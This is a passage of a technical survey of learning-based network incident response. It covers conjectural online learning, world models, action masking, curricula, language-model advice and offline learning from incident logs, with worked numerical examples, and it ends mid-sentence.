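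Rollout can improve a poor policy. On the test network with eight virtual servers, Hammar and colleagues measured an average cost of 106 for a base policy from dynamic programming. Looking one step ahead reduced the cost to 35 and took about a second per decision. The slower search that matched PPO on this network looks two steps ahead and then simulates the base policy for 20 more steps. When new background processes changed the alerts, the search's cost rose only from 20 to 21, while PPO's rose to 50. Such a planner needs an updated model after a change, and COL is an attempt to learn that model from the alerts.

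For COL, Hammar and colleagues prove two statements about rollout. Under the defender's conjecture, the new policy never costs more than the base policy. The true cost may still be higher if the conjecture is wrong. The second statement limits how far the new policy can be from optimal:

‖*J*<sub>rollout</sub> − *J*\*‖ ≤ [2γ<sup>ℓ</sup> / (1 − γ)] · ‖*J*<sub>base</sub> − *J*\*‖

*J*\* is the lowest possible cost against the actual opponent, and the bars mean the largest difference over all situations. The bound holds only if the conjecture correctly predicts the game for the next ℓ steps, so it does not cover the misspecified case that motivates the method. The bound is also loose. With one step of lookahead and γ = 0.9, the factor in brackets is 18. It falls below 1 only at 29 steps, or at 528 steps if γ = 0.99. Since computing time grows exponentially with ℓ, the measured results are a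 better reason to use rollout than the bound.

### What the defender learns when every candidate is wrong

If no candidate is true, the Bayesian update still favours those that predict the alerts best. Their error is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, the same measure that Hammar and Stadler used to choose an alert metric:

*K*(θ) = Σ<sub>*o*</sub> P(*o* | truth) · ln[ P(*o* | truth) / P(*o* | θ) ]

COL averages this over the beliefs that the defender has held so far. Hammar and colleagues prove that the defender's distribution eventually concentrates on the candidates with the smallest *K*. The theorem requires that:

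- there are finitely many candidates for the lookahead, and the set of candidates for θ is closed and bounded
- the defender starts with some probability on all of them
- every alert count that can occur has a positive probability under at least one candidate
- the logarithms of the alert probabilities vary smoothly enough with θ and the belief
- for the result about θ, the true parameters stay fixed

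The theorem does not say how long this takes.

The best-fitting attack model can still lead to a bad decision. Suppose an intruder keeps returning to a web server, and restoring the server costs 1 per step. The defender considers two candidates, a harmless scanner and a wiper (malware that destroys data). The intruder is actually a quieter wiper than the defender expects. For simplicity, the alerts do not depend on what the defender does.

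| | Chance of a high alert count | Cost of ignoring it for one step |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate: scanner | 20% | 0.5 |
| Candidate: wiper | 60% | 10 |
| Actual intruder: quiet wiper | 30% | 10 |

The divergence is 0.03 for the scanner and 0.18 for the wiper, so the scanner is the better fit. Each high count triples the odds for the wiper, and each low count doubles the odds for the scanner. If the defender starts with equal odds, the odds are 22 to 1 for the scanner after 20 typical steps, with 6 high counts and 14 low ones, and about 2,400 to 1 after 50 steps.

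COL restores the server whenever it draws the wiper, which happens in half of the steps at first but in only 4% after 20 steps, so the defender learns the wrong response. Averaging the costs over both candidates would not prevent this. The defender would restore at the start, when the expected cost of ignoring the intruder is 5.25, but would stop after 20 steps, when this cost is only about 0.90. Both methods fail because the update scores a candidate by how well it predicts alerts and ignores how costly a mistake would be.

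Adding the quiet wiper as a third candidate would fix the model, but the defender would still be slow to recognise it. The wiper's alerts resemble the scanner's, so the defender would need about 106 steps to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the wiper. At 30 seconds per step, the wiper could run for 53 minutes before the defender reached those odds.

### Berk-Nash equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium assumes that both players know how the game works. A Berk-Nash equilibrium replaces this knowledge with the best available conjecture. In the version that Hammar and colleagues define, three conditions hold:

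- Each player acts as well as possible given its conjectures, its lookahead and its base policy.
- Each player's conjectures have the smallest possible *K*, averaged over the beliefs that arise under these policies.
- The frequencies of these beliefs no longer change.

If COL converges, it converges to such an equilibrium, but it may never converge because stable frequencies do not always exist. If the conjectures exactly match the true alert probabilities and both players look infinitely far ahead, the result is also an equilibrium in the ordinary sense.

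The second condition allows a wrong conjecture to persist, because the defender's policy affects which data it receives. Suppose the defender overestimates the attacker's chance of success and therefore restores every server in every step. In this game, restoring always leaves the network clean, so the defender only sees alerts from a clean network. Every candidate for the attacker's success rate fits those alerts equally well, and the defender never discovers that it could restore less often. Exploring would help, but here that means leaving servers unrestored while an attacker may be present.

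### Tests on 64 virtual servers

The digital twin for the COL study ran 64 virtual servers, and Hammar and colleagues staged ten types of attack on it. They published 6,400 attack traces and estimated the alert distributions as unsmoothed frequencies from about 100,000 measurements. The alert count can take 26,178 values, so there are fewer than four measurements per value on average.

The first tests ran in a simulator that drew alerts from these estimates:

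| What the defender did not know | Candidates | Truth | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's lookahead | 1 or 2 steps | 1 step | Found the truth after 5 steps |
| Number of clients | 9 or 12 | 12 | Found the truth after 18 steps |
| Attacker's chance of success | 0, 0.05, 0.10, … 0.80 | 1 | Concentrated on the best-fitting candidates |

Only the last row is a case of misspecification, and it is mild because the candidates have the right form but stop short of the true value. In the other two cases, the defender's cost rose with the distance between its conjecture and the truth. In a further test, clients arrived at a rate that followed a long-term trend and regular peaks. The conjecture did not settle when the number of clients changed at every step, a case the theorem does not cover.

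Hammar and colleagues also compared how long the methods took to converge:

| Method | Minutes |
|---|---|
| COL, 2 candidates for the lookahead, 1 for θ | 6.7 |
| COL, 8 for the lookahead, 1 for θ | 137 |
| COL, 1 for the lookahead, 192 for θ | 30 |
| COL, 4 for the lookahead, 192 for θ | 195 |
| PPO against a fixed attacker | 9.2 |
| Neural fictitious self-play | about 919 |
| Fictitious play | about 4,800 |

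The methods cannot be compared directly, because they aim at different kinds of solution and make different assumptions about what the players know. Rollout also has an easier task, since it needs an action only for the current belief, while the other methods learn a policy for every belief. The comparison within COL is more informative. It shows that considering more candidates for θ takes little computation, while considering more candidates for how the attacker thinks takes a lot. When two reinforcement learners kept responding to each other's latest policy, the defender's cost rose and fell in a cycle, while with COL it was much steadier.

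The last test ran on the twin itself and compared COL with Snort. The defender could block the address behind an alert, and the alert probabilities changed at step 50:

| | Clients, before | Attacker, before | Clients, after | Attacker, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alert | 85% | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Medium priority | 10% | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| High priority | 5% | 30% | 30% | 80% |

Before the change, a medium alert is three times as likely to come from the attacker's traffic as from a client's, and afterwards the ratio reverses. A fixed rule that blocks on medium and high alerts would stop 60% of attack traffic and 15% of client traffic before the change, and 90% and 60% after it. A rule that blocks only on high alerts would stop 30% of attack traffic and 5% of client traffic before the change, and 80% and 30% after it. It therefore makes sense to switch from the first rule to the second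 when the change happens, and a defender that tracks the probabilities can do so.

The results fit this explanation. COL and Snort's high-priority rule blocked the least client traffic, while COL and the medium-priority rule blocked the most attack traffic. But the defender's only two candidate models were the two true probability tables, and the attacker attacked in every step. The test therefore shows that COL can switch between two correct models specified in advance, but not how it would perform after an unforeseen change.

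### Belief quantisation

The game in COL has only 65 states, from no compromised servers to 64. *Online Incident Response Planning under Model Misspecification* (Hammar and Li, 2025) applies the same idea to CAGE-2, which is far larger. Its method, MOBAL, also uses Bayesian learning to refine a conjectured model during the incident. It plans with this model using belief quantisation, which replaces the infinitely many possible beliefs with a finite set of representative ones so that dynamic programming can find a solution quickly.

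In the simplest version, every probability in a representative belief is a multiple of 1/*r*. With two states and *r* = 4, the representative probabilities of an attack are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. A belief of 0.40 is rounded to 0.5, and one of 0.84 to 0.75. The defender then takes the action computed for the rounded belief. With *n* states, the number of representative beliefs is

(*n* + *r* − 1)! / [*r*! (*n* − 1)!]

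Eight servers that are each either safe or compromised have 256 joint states. With *r* = 2, this gives 32,896 representative beliefs, the number that Hammar and colleagues used on their test network. With *r* = 1, each representative belief places all probability on one state, so there are as many representative beliefs as states. They used *r* = 1 for the 427,500 combinations in CAGE-2.

They also prove that rounding makes the estimated cost differ from the optimal cost by at most ε/(1 − γ), where ε is the largest difference in optimal cost between two beliefs that share a representative. Rounding is therefore safe where the cost is nearly flat, but the error can be large where a small change in belief changes the cost a lot. In a test with one server, the actual error was smaller than the bound, and the bound became more accurate as *r* increased.

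Hammar and Li bound this quantisation error and the error from a misspecified model. More computing reduces only the quantisation error. They also prove that the learning is asymptotically consistent, meaning that the conjecture ends up fitting the observations as well as any candidate can. As in COL, this result covers alerts but not costs. On CAGE-2, they report that MOBAL adapted better than earlier methods and was more robust to a wrong model. Earlier comparisons on this benchmark never gave a planner the wrong attacker. However, the benchmark's attackers are short scripts, so it is much easier to write down a candidate close to the truth than it would be for a real intruder.

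### Who writes the candidates

Both methods reduce what a designer has to know about the attacker, but both still need an attack model. The designer can give a range for the attacker's success rate instead of a single number, but someone still decides to treat the success rate as uncertain and the list of attacker actions as known. In the NotPetya case, a wider range of numbers would not have helped if every candidate was a form of ransomware.

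Some newer work uses a language model to suggest what the attacker is doing. The agent in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) reads logs and alerts, forms a conjecture about the attack and simulates the results of different responses. If the observations differ from the simulated ones, it revises the conjecture. *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026) infers a sequence of attack steps from a set of admissible ones, checks it on a digital twin and uses it to plan the recovery. Language models are trained on text about many more attacks than a designer could list by hand, so the candidate set should be much wider. But their suggestions don't come with the known starting probabilities that the convergence theorem requires.

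*Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (Gao, Li and Hammar, 2026) still uses rollout to decide which machine to recover first, while a language model writes the commands. On a network of five servers, this reduced recovery time by 15.1% on average compared with leading language models working alone. The planner has its own modelling error, because it treats the servers' states as independent when it computes the belief, although the attack spreads from one server to the next.

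### Misleading the update

An attacker can also exploit the learning. In the example with the scanner and the wiper, a real scanner causes high counts in only 20% of steps, but any intruder who causes them in fewer than 39% will eventually pass for the scanner. The wiper can therefore still cause some high counts, as long as its behavior is closer to the scanner model than to the wiper model.

An intruder can strengthen the deception by staying quiet for longer. Suppose it behaves like the quiet wiper for 200 steps and then starts a noisy attack. From equal odds, one high count would make the wiper the more likely candidate. After 200 quiet steps, it takes 29 high counts in a row, or more than 14 minutes. A defender could give recent alerts more weight, but its conjecture would then vary more by chance.

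COL does not model an attacker that holds back to change which model the defender will believe later. Its attacker knows the defender's conjectures but takes the defender's current policy as given when it plans. Economists who study learning with wrong models have found that when learning is slow, for instance because information is hard to acquire, even a tiny error in the set of candidate models can make learning fail completely. A defender who must inspect machines one by one to find a quiet intruder may well face this problem.

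## Learning on the running network from few interactions

Conjectural Online Learning can correct an attack model while the system runs, but only within a set of candidates specified in advance. A defender that learned the dynamics by trial on the network itself would not need this set. It would also avoid a simulator's errors, such as unrealistic user traffic or commands that never fail. However, a defender can run only a few trials on real software.

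### What an interaction costs

In *CyGIL* (2021), an emulated network for training agents, actions took from under a second to a couple of minutes, and resetting the network took 3 to 40 seconds. Training took several hours to a few days, even for small problems. Li, El Rami and colleagues (2023) cut this to minutes in *Enabling A Network AI Gym for Autonomous Cyber Agents* by generating a simulator from the emulator, so the defender again learned from a copy.

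*FOE-Dreamer*, from November 2026, keeps the training on real software. Its test network has eight hosts: two public web servers, a time server, a database server, an internal web server and three workstations. Scripted users browse, log in, query the database and transfer files. Every five seconds, the defender receives each host's alert count and a few other signals, such as whether the host is up and whether a decoy has been touched. It can then isolate a host, reboot it, log it more closely, place a decoy or do nothing. An episode lasts 100 steps, or about eight minutes, and eight copies of the network run in parallel for three days. That allows at most

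3 × 86,400 / 5 × 8 = 414,720 steps

Restoring the hosts after each episode takes 35 to 90 seconds, which lowers the limit to between 350,000 and 390,000 steps. Any pause for learning lowers it further. Ten million steps would take 72 days on the eight copies.

A company has only one production network and cannot restore all of it from a snapshot every eight minutes. On a single network, 414,720 steps would take 24 days. Exploration would also interrupt the company's work, because isolating a host disconnects its users and rebooting it ends their sessions. A defender that chose at random among the five kinds of action would isolate or reboot a host about 40 times in eight minutes.

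### Practising inside a learned model

A world model lets the defender get more practice out of each real step. *FOE-Dreamer* and *CyberWorld* both build on Dreamer, a family of methods from games and robotics. A neural network compresses what the defender has observed into a list of numbers, the latent state. At every step, the model predicts this state from the previous latent state and the defender's action, and makes a second estimate that also uses the new observation.

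The two estimates correspond to the two stages of the belief update. But the numbers in a latent state have no fixed meaning, so an operator cannot read a probability from them, such as a 30% chance that the database server is compromised.

Once the predictions are good enough, the program can continue a sequence without any new observations. The defender then practises on these imagined sequences. Each round of training in *FOE-Dreamer* has four steps:

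1. Play one episode in each of the eight copies and store the 800 real steps.
2. Fit the world model to samples from all the stored steps.
3. Start from stored situations and imagine 30 steps ahead under the current policy.
4. Improve the actor and the critic on the imagined sequences.

Three days leave time for fewer than 500 rounds. Unlike PPO, this method keeps reusing old steps to improve the model.

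### Separating the defender, the users and the attacker

A single latent state mixes several causes. If the defender isolates a host just as an administrator starts a scan, the learner may conclude that isolation causes alerts. *FOE-Dreamer* therefore divides the latent state into three parts:

- The **defender part**, *d*, describes what the defender's actions change, such as which hosts are isolated.
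- The **user part**, *x*, describes background activity.
- The **attacker embedding**, τ, is a list of 64 numbers that summarises the attacker's recent behaviour. A separate network computes it from the last ten observations and defender actions.

The model predicts the first two parts by different rules:

P(*d*<sub>*t*</sub> | *d*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, *x*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, *a*<sub>*t*−1</sub>) and P(*x*<sub>*t*</sub> | *x*<sub>*t*−1</sub>)

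Only the first rule includes the defender's action *a*, which makes the model more likely to store the effects of that action in *d*. The separation is incomplete because *d* also depends on the previous *x*. It also assumes that users behave the same whatever the defender does, which is false when the defender isolates their machine.

The policy receives *d* and τ but not *x*. Leaving out *x* shields the policy from random changes in user traffic, but may also make it harder for the policy to tell when isolating a host would interrupt many people, even though the reward penalises such interruptions.

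### The training loss

The whole program minimises

*L* = *L*<sub>model</sub> + 0.5 · *L*<sub>policy</sub> + 0.3 · *L*<sub>attacker</sub>

The first term trains the world model. For each stored step, it is

*L*<sub>model</sub> = −log P(*o*<sub>*t*</sub> | *d*<sub>*t*</sub>, *x*<sub>*t*</sub>) − log P(*r*<sub>*t*</sub> | *d*<sub>*t*</sub>, *x*<sub>*t*</sub>, τ<sub>*t*</sub>) + KL<sub>*d*</sub> + 0.5 · KL<sub>*x*</sub>

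The two logarithms penalise a latent state from which the model cannot reconstruct the observation *o* and the reward *r*. The other two terms are Kullback-Leibler divergences between the estimate made with the new observation and the prediction made without it. Suppose the model predicts a 10% chance that a host is offline, and the observation raises this to 80%. The divergence is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.9) = 1.36. It would be zero if the model had predicted 80%. These terms matter because imagined sequences consist entirely of predictions.

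*L*<sub>policy</sub> is the actor-critic loss on the imagined sequences. The last term trains the attacker embedding to predict what the attacker will do next and to which host:

*L*<sub>attacker</sub> = −log P(attacker's next action) − log P(attacker's next target)

Computing it requires labels for the attacker's actions, which the testbed supplies during training. The finished defender works without them.

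### Results on eight hosts

The defender faced two scripted attackers. "Avoidant" leaves a host at the first sign of a decoy, and "Enticed" carries on if the target looks valuable enough. These are the total rewards per episode after three days of training, averaged over five seeds, where closer to zero is better:

| Defender | Against Avoidant | Against Enticed |
|---|---|---|
| *FOE-Dreamer* | −48 ± 7 | −38 ± 5 |
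| Without the separate user part | −62 ± 12 | −48 ± 11 |
| Without the user part or the attacker embedding | −78 ± 16 | −58 ± 14 |
| Rainbow | −102 ± 20 | −76 ± 17 |
| IQN | −118 ± 26 | −84 ± 21 |
| Expert rules | −138 ± 18 | −88 ± 15 |
| Random actions | −152 ± 28 | −242 ± 38 |
| No action | −178 ± 24 | −285 ± 32 |

Rainbow and IQN are advanced forms of Q-learning that use no world model. The expert rules are to plant decoys at the start, isolate any host where an intruder touches a decoy or an escalation alert appears, and reboot that host later.

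The lead over Rainbow is about five standard errors or more against both attackers, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Against Avoidant the lead is 54 points, of which an ordinary world model accounts for 24, the attacker embedding for 16 and the separate user part for 14. Each of these smaller differences is only about two standard errors, so their sizes are uncertain. The experiment did not test a version with the user part but no attacker embedding.

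The comparison favours the full system because Rainbow and IQN received no labels for the attacker's actions. The version with neither extra part did not use the labels either, so comparing it with Rainbow is fairest. It leads Rainbow by 24 points against Avoidant and 18 against Enticed. The baselines did not include PPO, the most common method in this field, so the results do not show how it would have done in the same three days.

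A further test checked whether the latent parts had learned their intended roles. A linear formula explained 72–79% of the variation in user activity from the user part but only 14–18% from the defender part. Another formula predicted the defender's action correctly 71% of the time from the defender part and 21% from the user part, compared with 17% by chance. The result for defender actions is less informative because the policy chooses its actions from the defender part.

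The trained defender still made recognisable mistakes. It sometimes used up its decoys in the first 30 steps and had none left when Enticed moved to a second host. Against Avoidant, it sometimes repeatedly isolated and restored a host while the embedding was uncertain, which interrupted users with no benefit.

*FOE-Dreamer* uses "operational network" to mean an emulation with real software, not a company's network with real users and intruders. The two attackers never adapted, and the defender faced the same two in training and testing. Labels for the attacker's actions are easy to get when the experimenter runs the attacker, but a company would have to reconstruct them after each incident, and could do so only for intrusions it had noticed. The three days cover only one training run and exclude the search for good settings, such as the loss weights.

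### How much a world model saves

*CyberWorld* compares a world model directly with PPO, though in a simulator. The defender places decoys in a network of 15 hosts and receives a large penalty if it exceeds a limit. The table gives the number of steps before the average reward over recent episodes first exceeded that of a simple rule that places decoys and then stops. The step counts are averaged over only the runs that reached this point, and the brackets show how many out of three did.

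| Attacker | Standard PPO | PPO with a graph network | World model with a graph network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server downtime | 3,078,400 (1) | 25,875 (2) | 3,600 (3) |
| Server downtime, following the network's links | 2,310,400 (2) | 4,017 (3) | 5,525 (2) |
| Data theft | 2,630,400 (2) | 11,367 (3) | 4,600 (3) |
| Data theft, following the network's links | Never (0) | 9,117 (3) | 15,750 (3) |

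At five seconds a step on one network, the world model's 3,600 steps would take five hours and standard PPO's 2.3 million would take 134 days. The world model is not the main reason for this gap, since PPO learned about as quickly when given the same network graph and the same small budget, and learned faster than the world model against two of the four attackers. Standard PPO's step counts are also hard to compare with the others because it used 128 parallel simulators and a different evaluation schedule.

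The world model's clearer advantage is that it kept more of what it had learned. Late in training, PPO with the graph network incurred more than 200 decoy penalties per 100 episodes against each of the two downtime attackers, while the world model incurred 2 and 15. Even so, after first beating the simple rule, the world model beat it in only 30–49% of later episodes. On 100 hosts, the same budget covered only 157 episodes, and most world-model runs never beat the rule.

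The imagined sequences are least accurate about the attacker's most important actions. When *CyberWorld* ran its model forward without new observations, the model predicted the general state of the hosts roughly correctly but could miss the moment when alerts began on another host. It also often predicted a reward near zero when the attacker touched a decoy. A policy trained on such sequences may get too few examples of attacks spreading. A better model would help, but the defender can observe the attacker's progress only through occasional alerts.

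### Action masking

A defender can also save trials by never attempting actions that cannot work. An action mask *m* is 1 for a permitted action and 0 for any other, and the masked policy is

π<sub>mask</sub>(*a* | *o*) = *m*(*a*) · π(*a* | *o*) / Σ<sub>*a*′</sub> *m*(*a*′) · π(*a*′ | *o*)

Suppose a policy gives a probability of 0.4 to waiting, 0.3 to containing a machine, 0.2 to removing its malware and 0.1 to recovering it. If the machine must be contained before the last two steps, the mask rules them out until it is. The probabilities become 0.57 for waiting and 0.43 for containing, and the learner wastes no trials on the other two.

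Wilson, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Action Masking and Curriculum Learning Techniques to Improve Data Efficiency*, tested this on a simulated control system for a ship's propulsion and chilled water. In the hard version, every machine has a 3% chance of a false alert per step, an infected machine raises an alert only 75% of the time, and a quarter of the defender's actions fail. A security expert helped to choose the masks. The defender may not:

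- contain or clean a machine that has no alert
- contain a machine that is already contained
- clean or recover a machine that is not contained
- act on a machine while another action on it is in progress
- recover a critical machine that is online

They trained PPO for 2.5 million steps with four seeds. Mean rewards per episode were:

| Defender | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.977 | 0.104 | −2.791 |
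| PPO with masks | 0.977 | 0.816 | −0.743 |
| PPO with a curriculum | – | – | −0.569 |
| PPO with both | – | – | 0.137 |
| Hand-written rules | 0.988 | 0.883 | −1.895 |

In the easy version, masks cut the training needed for near-optimal play from about a million steps to under 100,000. In the hard version, PPO with masks got a much better result in less than a million steps than plain PPO did in 2.5 million. But a million steps at five seconds each would take 58 days on one network, so masks alone don't make training on a running network practical.

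The masks contain much of the defence that PPO was meant to learn. They enforce the order of contain, clean and recover. The hand-written rules follow the same order, and they did better than masked PPO in the easy and medium versions. A mask can also forbid a good action. For example, the first mask stops the defender from containing a neighbour of an infected machine until the neighbour raises its own alert. Wilson and colleagues point out that the masks must stay in place after training, so they become part of the deployed system.

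A short trial can also make a useful mask look harmful. Rice and colleagues trained KEEP, the CAGE-4 defender, with and without its check for unfinished actions. After 100 updates (250,000 steps), the version without the check was ahead with all four seeds, by 1,213 points on average. From 200 updates on, it was behind with all four. A three-day budget like that of *FOE-Dreamer* would end between 100 and 200 updates. However, the check also changes how the learner assigns rewards to actions, so this comparison is not a test of masking alone. In another CAGE-4 test, *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) found that waiting for actions to finish and adding extra rewards were not enough on their own to improve PPO.

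### Curricula

A curriculum starts with easy tasks and makes them harder as the learner improves. Wilson and colleagues trained their defender on the easy version first, then moved it to the medium version after 850,000 steps and the hard version after 1.7 million. With masks, the defender learned each stage sooner, so they switched at 250,000 and 750,000 steps. Combining the curriculum with masks was the only method that earned a positive reward in the hard version.

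*Training RL Agents for Multi-Objective Network Defense Tasks* (Molina-Markham, Robaina and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the difficulty of training tasks automatically, adding hosts, subnets, infected machines or more varied attacker behaviour when the defender's score is high and removing some when it falls. With the same amount of training, the defender succeeded on harder tasks than when tasks were chosen at random or changed in small steps without regard to difficulty. After five million steps, it stopped attacks on a network of 200 hosts better than a defender trained only on a fixed task, but provided worse service when there was no attack.

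Curricula are hard to use on a running network because the operator can't start training with perfect alerts or a slow attacker. These easy stages need a simulator or a specially built emulation. The designer also has to decide what an easy attacker does, so a curriculum reduces the number of trials by adding assumptions to the attack model.

### Advice from a language model

Some newer methods replace early exploration with advice from a language model. In *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making*, Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2025) used a model trained on security texts to guide a defender trained with PPO. A mask, relaxed as training went on, steered the defender towards the recommended actions, and an extra loss term trained its network to match the model's recommendations. In a simulator based on CAGE-2, the defender earned more than twice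 the reward of plain PPO early in training and settled on a good policy about 4,500 episodes sooner.

Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models into Lightweight Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained a small network to copy the teacher in 240 episodes, without using a reward. Plain PPO ran for 50,000 episodes, or 1.6 million steps, and its average never stayed above the copy's. At the same episode length, 240 episodes are about 7,700 steps, or 11 hours at five seconds a step. The total amount of interaction was higher, because they had first refined the teacher's instructions by repeatedly testing them in the simulator.

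The copy also inherits the teacher's mistakes. Tholl and colleagues tried seven ways to let a taught defender keep improving from rewards, and none consistently did better than the teacher. On a seven-host network, plain PPO overtook the copy after about 700 episodes.

In another method, the language model affects only the reward. *Ask the Expert* (Martinez, Satyam and colleagues, 2026) gave PPO a small bonus for following the model's advice when an attack reached a new host. On CAGE-2 against B-line, the defender scored −61.3 after 100,000 steps, compared with −89.7 for plain PPO, but by 300,000 steps the gap had narrowed, with scores of −17.9 and −21.5. Martinez and colleagues wrote different instructions for B-line and Meander, so the language model received a description of the attacker's habits. Their program also identified compromised hosts from the simulator's breakdown of the reward,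 which nobody could produce on a running network without already knowing where the intruder was.

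## Learning from recorded incidents

The methods described so far need trials on a network, an emulated copy or a simulator. Many companies keep records of past incidents, including the alerts, the analysts' responses and sometimes the outcome. Learning from these records alone would not interrupt anyone or require a scripted attacker.

Off-policy learning means evaluating or improving one policy with data that a different policy produced. Neural fictitious self-play does this when it reuses old games, but it can correct a wrong estimate by playing new ones. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines offline reinforcement learning as learning from historical data without further interaction with the environment.

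### What a log leaves out

A log shows the result of the response that the analysts took, never of the others. Suppose a company has records of 1,000 infected machines, 800 with a mild infection and 200 with a severe one. The analysts isolated 10% of the mild cases and 90% of the severe ones. The log shows how often the infection then spread to another machine:

| | Mild infection | Severe infection | All machines |
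|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated | 4 of 80 (5%) | 72 of 180 (40%) | 76 of 260 (29%) |
| Left connected | 72 of 720 (10%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 88 of 740 (12%) |

Isolation halves the risk in both groups. A program that compares only the totals will still learn that isolation is harmful, because the analysts isolated the machines most likely to spread the infection anyway. Severity is a confounder, meaning it influences both the choice of response and the outcome.

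### Reweighting the records

Importance weighting corrects for the analysts' habits by giving more weight to responses they seldom chose. Let *x* be what the log records about a case, *a* the response and *y* the outcome. The estimated result of a new policy π is

*V*(π) = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> [ π(*a*<sub>*i*</sub> | *x*<sub>*i*</sub>) / π<sub>log</sub>(*a*<sub>*i*</sub> | *x*<sub>*i*</sub>) ] · *y*<sub>*i*</sub>

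where π<sub>log</sub> is the probability that the analysts chose that response. For a policy that isolates every machine, an isolated mild case has a weight of 1/0.1 = 10 and an isolated severe case has a weight of 1/0.9 = 1.11. The estimate is (4 × 10 + 72 × 1.11)/1,000 = 12%. For a policy that isolates none, it is (72 × 1.11 + 16 × 10)/1,000 = 24%. Both are correct.

The second estimate depends heavily on 20 severe cases that the analysts left connected, each counted ten times. This reliance on a few cases grows with the length of an incident, because the weights of successive decisions multiply. If the analysts agreed with the new policy half the time at each of ten decisions, only one incident in 1,024 would follow the new policy throughout.

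A fixed playbook is worse still, because it gives some responses a probability of zero, which leaves their weights undefined. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (Narita, Okumura and colleagues, 2022) extended off-policy evaluation to some deterministic rules and applied it to an online platform's coupons. The other solution is to vary the responses deliberately. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) notes that the policy that collects the data may need to cover many actions, but a firm also wants it to serve users well. A company could isolate a random tenth of mildly infected machines with little harm, but few would leave severely infected ones connected to get better data.

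Weighting also fails if the log omits the confounder. Suppose the analysts learned how severe each infection was by phoning the user but didn't record it. The program can then use only the overall isolation rate of 26%, so its estimates return to the misleading 29% and 12%, and adding more such records would not correct them.

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes sensitivity analysis as one remedy. The designer sets a limit on how much the missing information could matter and gets a range instead of a single estimate. If that information changed the odds of isolation by at most a factor of two, the range is 13–53% for isolating every machine and 9–16% for isolating none. The ranges overlap, so the records no longer count as evidence against isolation. But both ranges exclude the true values of 12% and 24%, because the missing information, severity, changed the odds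 by far more than a factor of two.

Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, found that even slight confounding can heavily bias an estimate if it affects every decision in an episode, but they obtained useful bounds when it affects only one. Security response may often be the harder case, since an analyst who has spoken to the user will remember the conversation at every later decision.

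### Avoiding responses the records do not cover

Importance weighting evaluates a proposed policy. An offline learner can use Q-learning to find a better one, but the neural network that estimates action values also produces estimates for actions that nobody took. Some of these estimates are too high, which leads the learner to choose those actions, and it can't correct the errors because it never tries the actions during training.

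Conservative Q-learning adds a penalty to the training loss for each recorded step:

α · [ ln Σ<sub>*a*</sub> e<sup>*Q*(*s*, *a*)</sup> − *Q*(*s*, *a*<sub>log</sub>) ]

Here *a*<sub>log</sub> is the recorded action and α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the analysts always waited in some situation, and the network estimates a value of −2 for waiting and +1 for rebuilding the server. With α = 1, the penalty is 3.05. Lowering the estimate for rebuilding to −4 reduces the penalty to 0.13, so training pushes that estimate down and the learner keeps waiting. This is sensible if the analysts had good reasons to wait, but the learner will also miss a rebuild that would have been better. *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) adds that the method is often unstable and very sensitive to its settings, which are hard to tune without new trials.

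### Copying the analysts

Behavioural cloning trains a network to choose what the analysts chose, regardless of the outcomes. *OIL-AD* (2024) describes it as simple and efficient but poor at recovering from distribution shift, meaning situations unlike those in the data. In the example, a perfect copy of the analysts would let 16.4% of infections spread, compared with 12% for a policy of isolating every machine. If the log omits severity, a copy that isolates 26% of machines at random would let 21% spread, more than the analysts it learned from.

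There is little evidence that offline learning works for security response. *Real-time Network Intrusion Detection via Decision Transformers* (2023) uses it for detection. *Policy-Guided Threat Hunting* (2026) trains a policy to contain a threat or do nothing, but rewards it according to whether the activity was malicious. This is closer to classification than to learning from the effects of a response.

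Imitation has made more progress, mostly on parts of the analyst's job. *ContextBuddy* (2025) learns which additional information analysts look up when they investigate an alert. *IC-SECURE* (Kremer, Wudali and colleagues, 2023) recommends the next step to an analyst writing a playbook, and its first suggestion was right more than 80% of the time.

The largest example is a Microsoft product that recommends actions to security teams, described in *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024). Every week, the product trains a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) on the actions customers recorded. The forest's inputs include the organisation's identity, so it can learn each team's habits. On incidents outside its training data, its recommendations had a precision of 99% and a recall of 62%.

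The labels are the customers' own actions, so these figures appear to measure agreement with analysts, not whether a response stopped the attack. If a team habitually isolates machines too late, a program with a perfect score does the same. Freitas and Gharib also released a dataset of a million real incidents with the analysts' verdicts on whether each was a true threat. The verdicts are valuable for deciding which incidents deserve attention, but we can't learn from them what another response would have achieved.

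### Planning recovery with a language model

A language model's training text describes many more incidents than one company's log contains. Hammar and colleagues, in a paper published at the NDSS security conference in 2026, built a response planner from a language model with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a company's own hardware. They fine-tuned the model (continued its training) on 68,000 instruction-answer pairs. In some pairs, the answer is the next response to take given the logs, and in others it is how far the recovery has progressed. This training is behavioural cloning with text, because it raises the probability of each word in the recorded answer.

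The planner describes progress by a recovery state with six parts, each either 0 or 1:

- **Containment:** the attack can no longer spread.
- **Assessment:** the defender knows its scope and severity.
- **Preservation:** the forensic evidence is safe.
- **Eviction:** the attacker has lost access, and any malicious code is gone.
- **Hardening:** the same attack would not work again.
- **Restoration:** services and user access are back.

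Recovery starts at (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), and the recovery time is the number of actions taken until all six parts are 1. One action can complete several parts. For instance, a traffic filter may both contain the attack and evict the attacker in a denial-of-service attack.

At every step, the program does the following:

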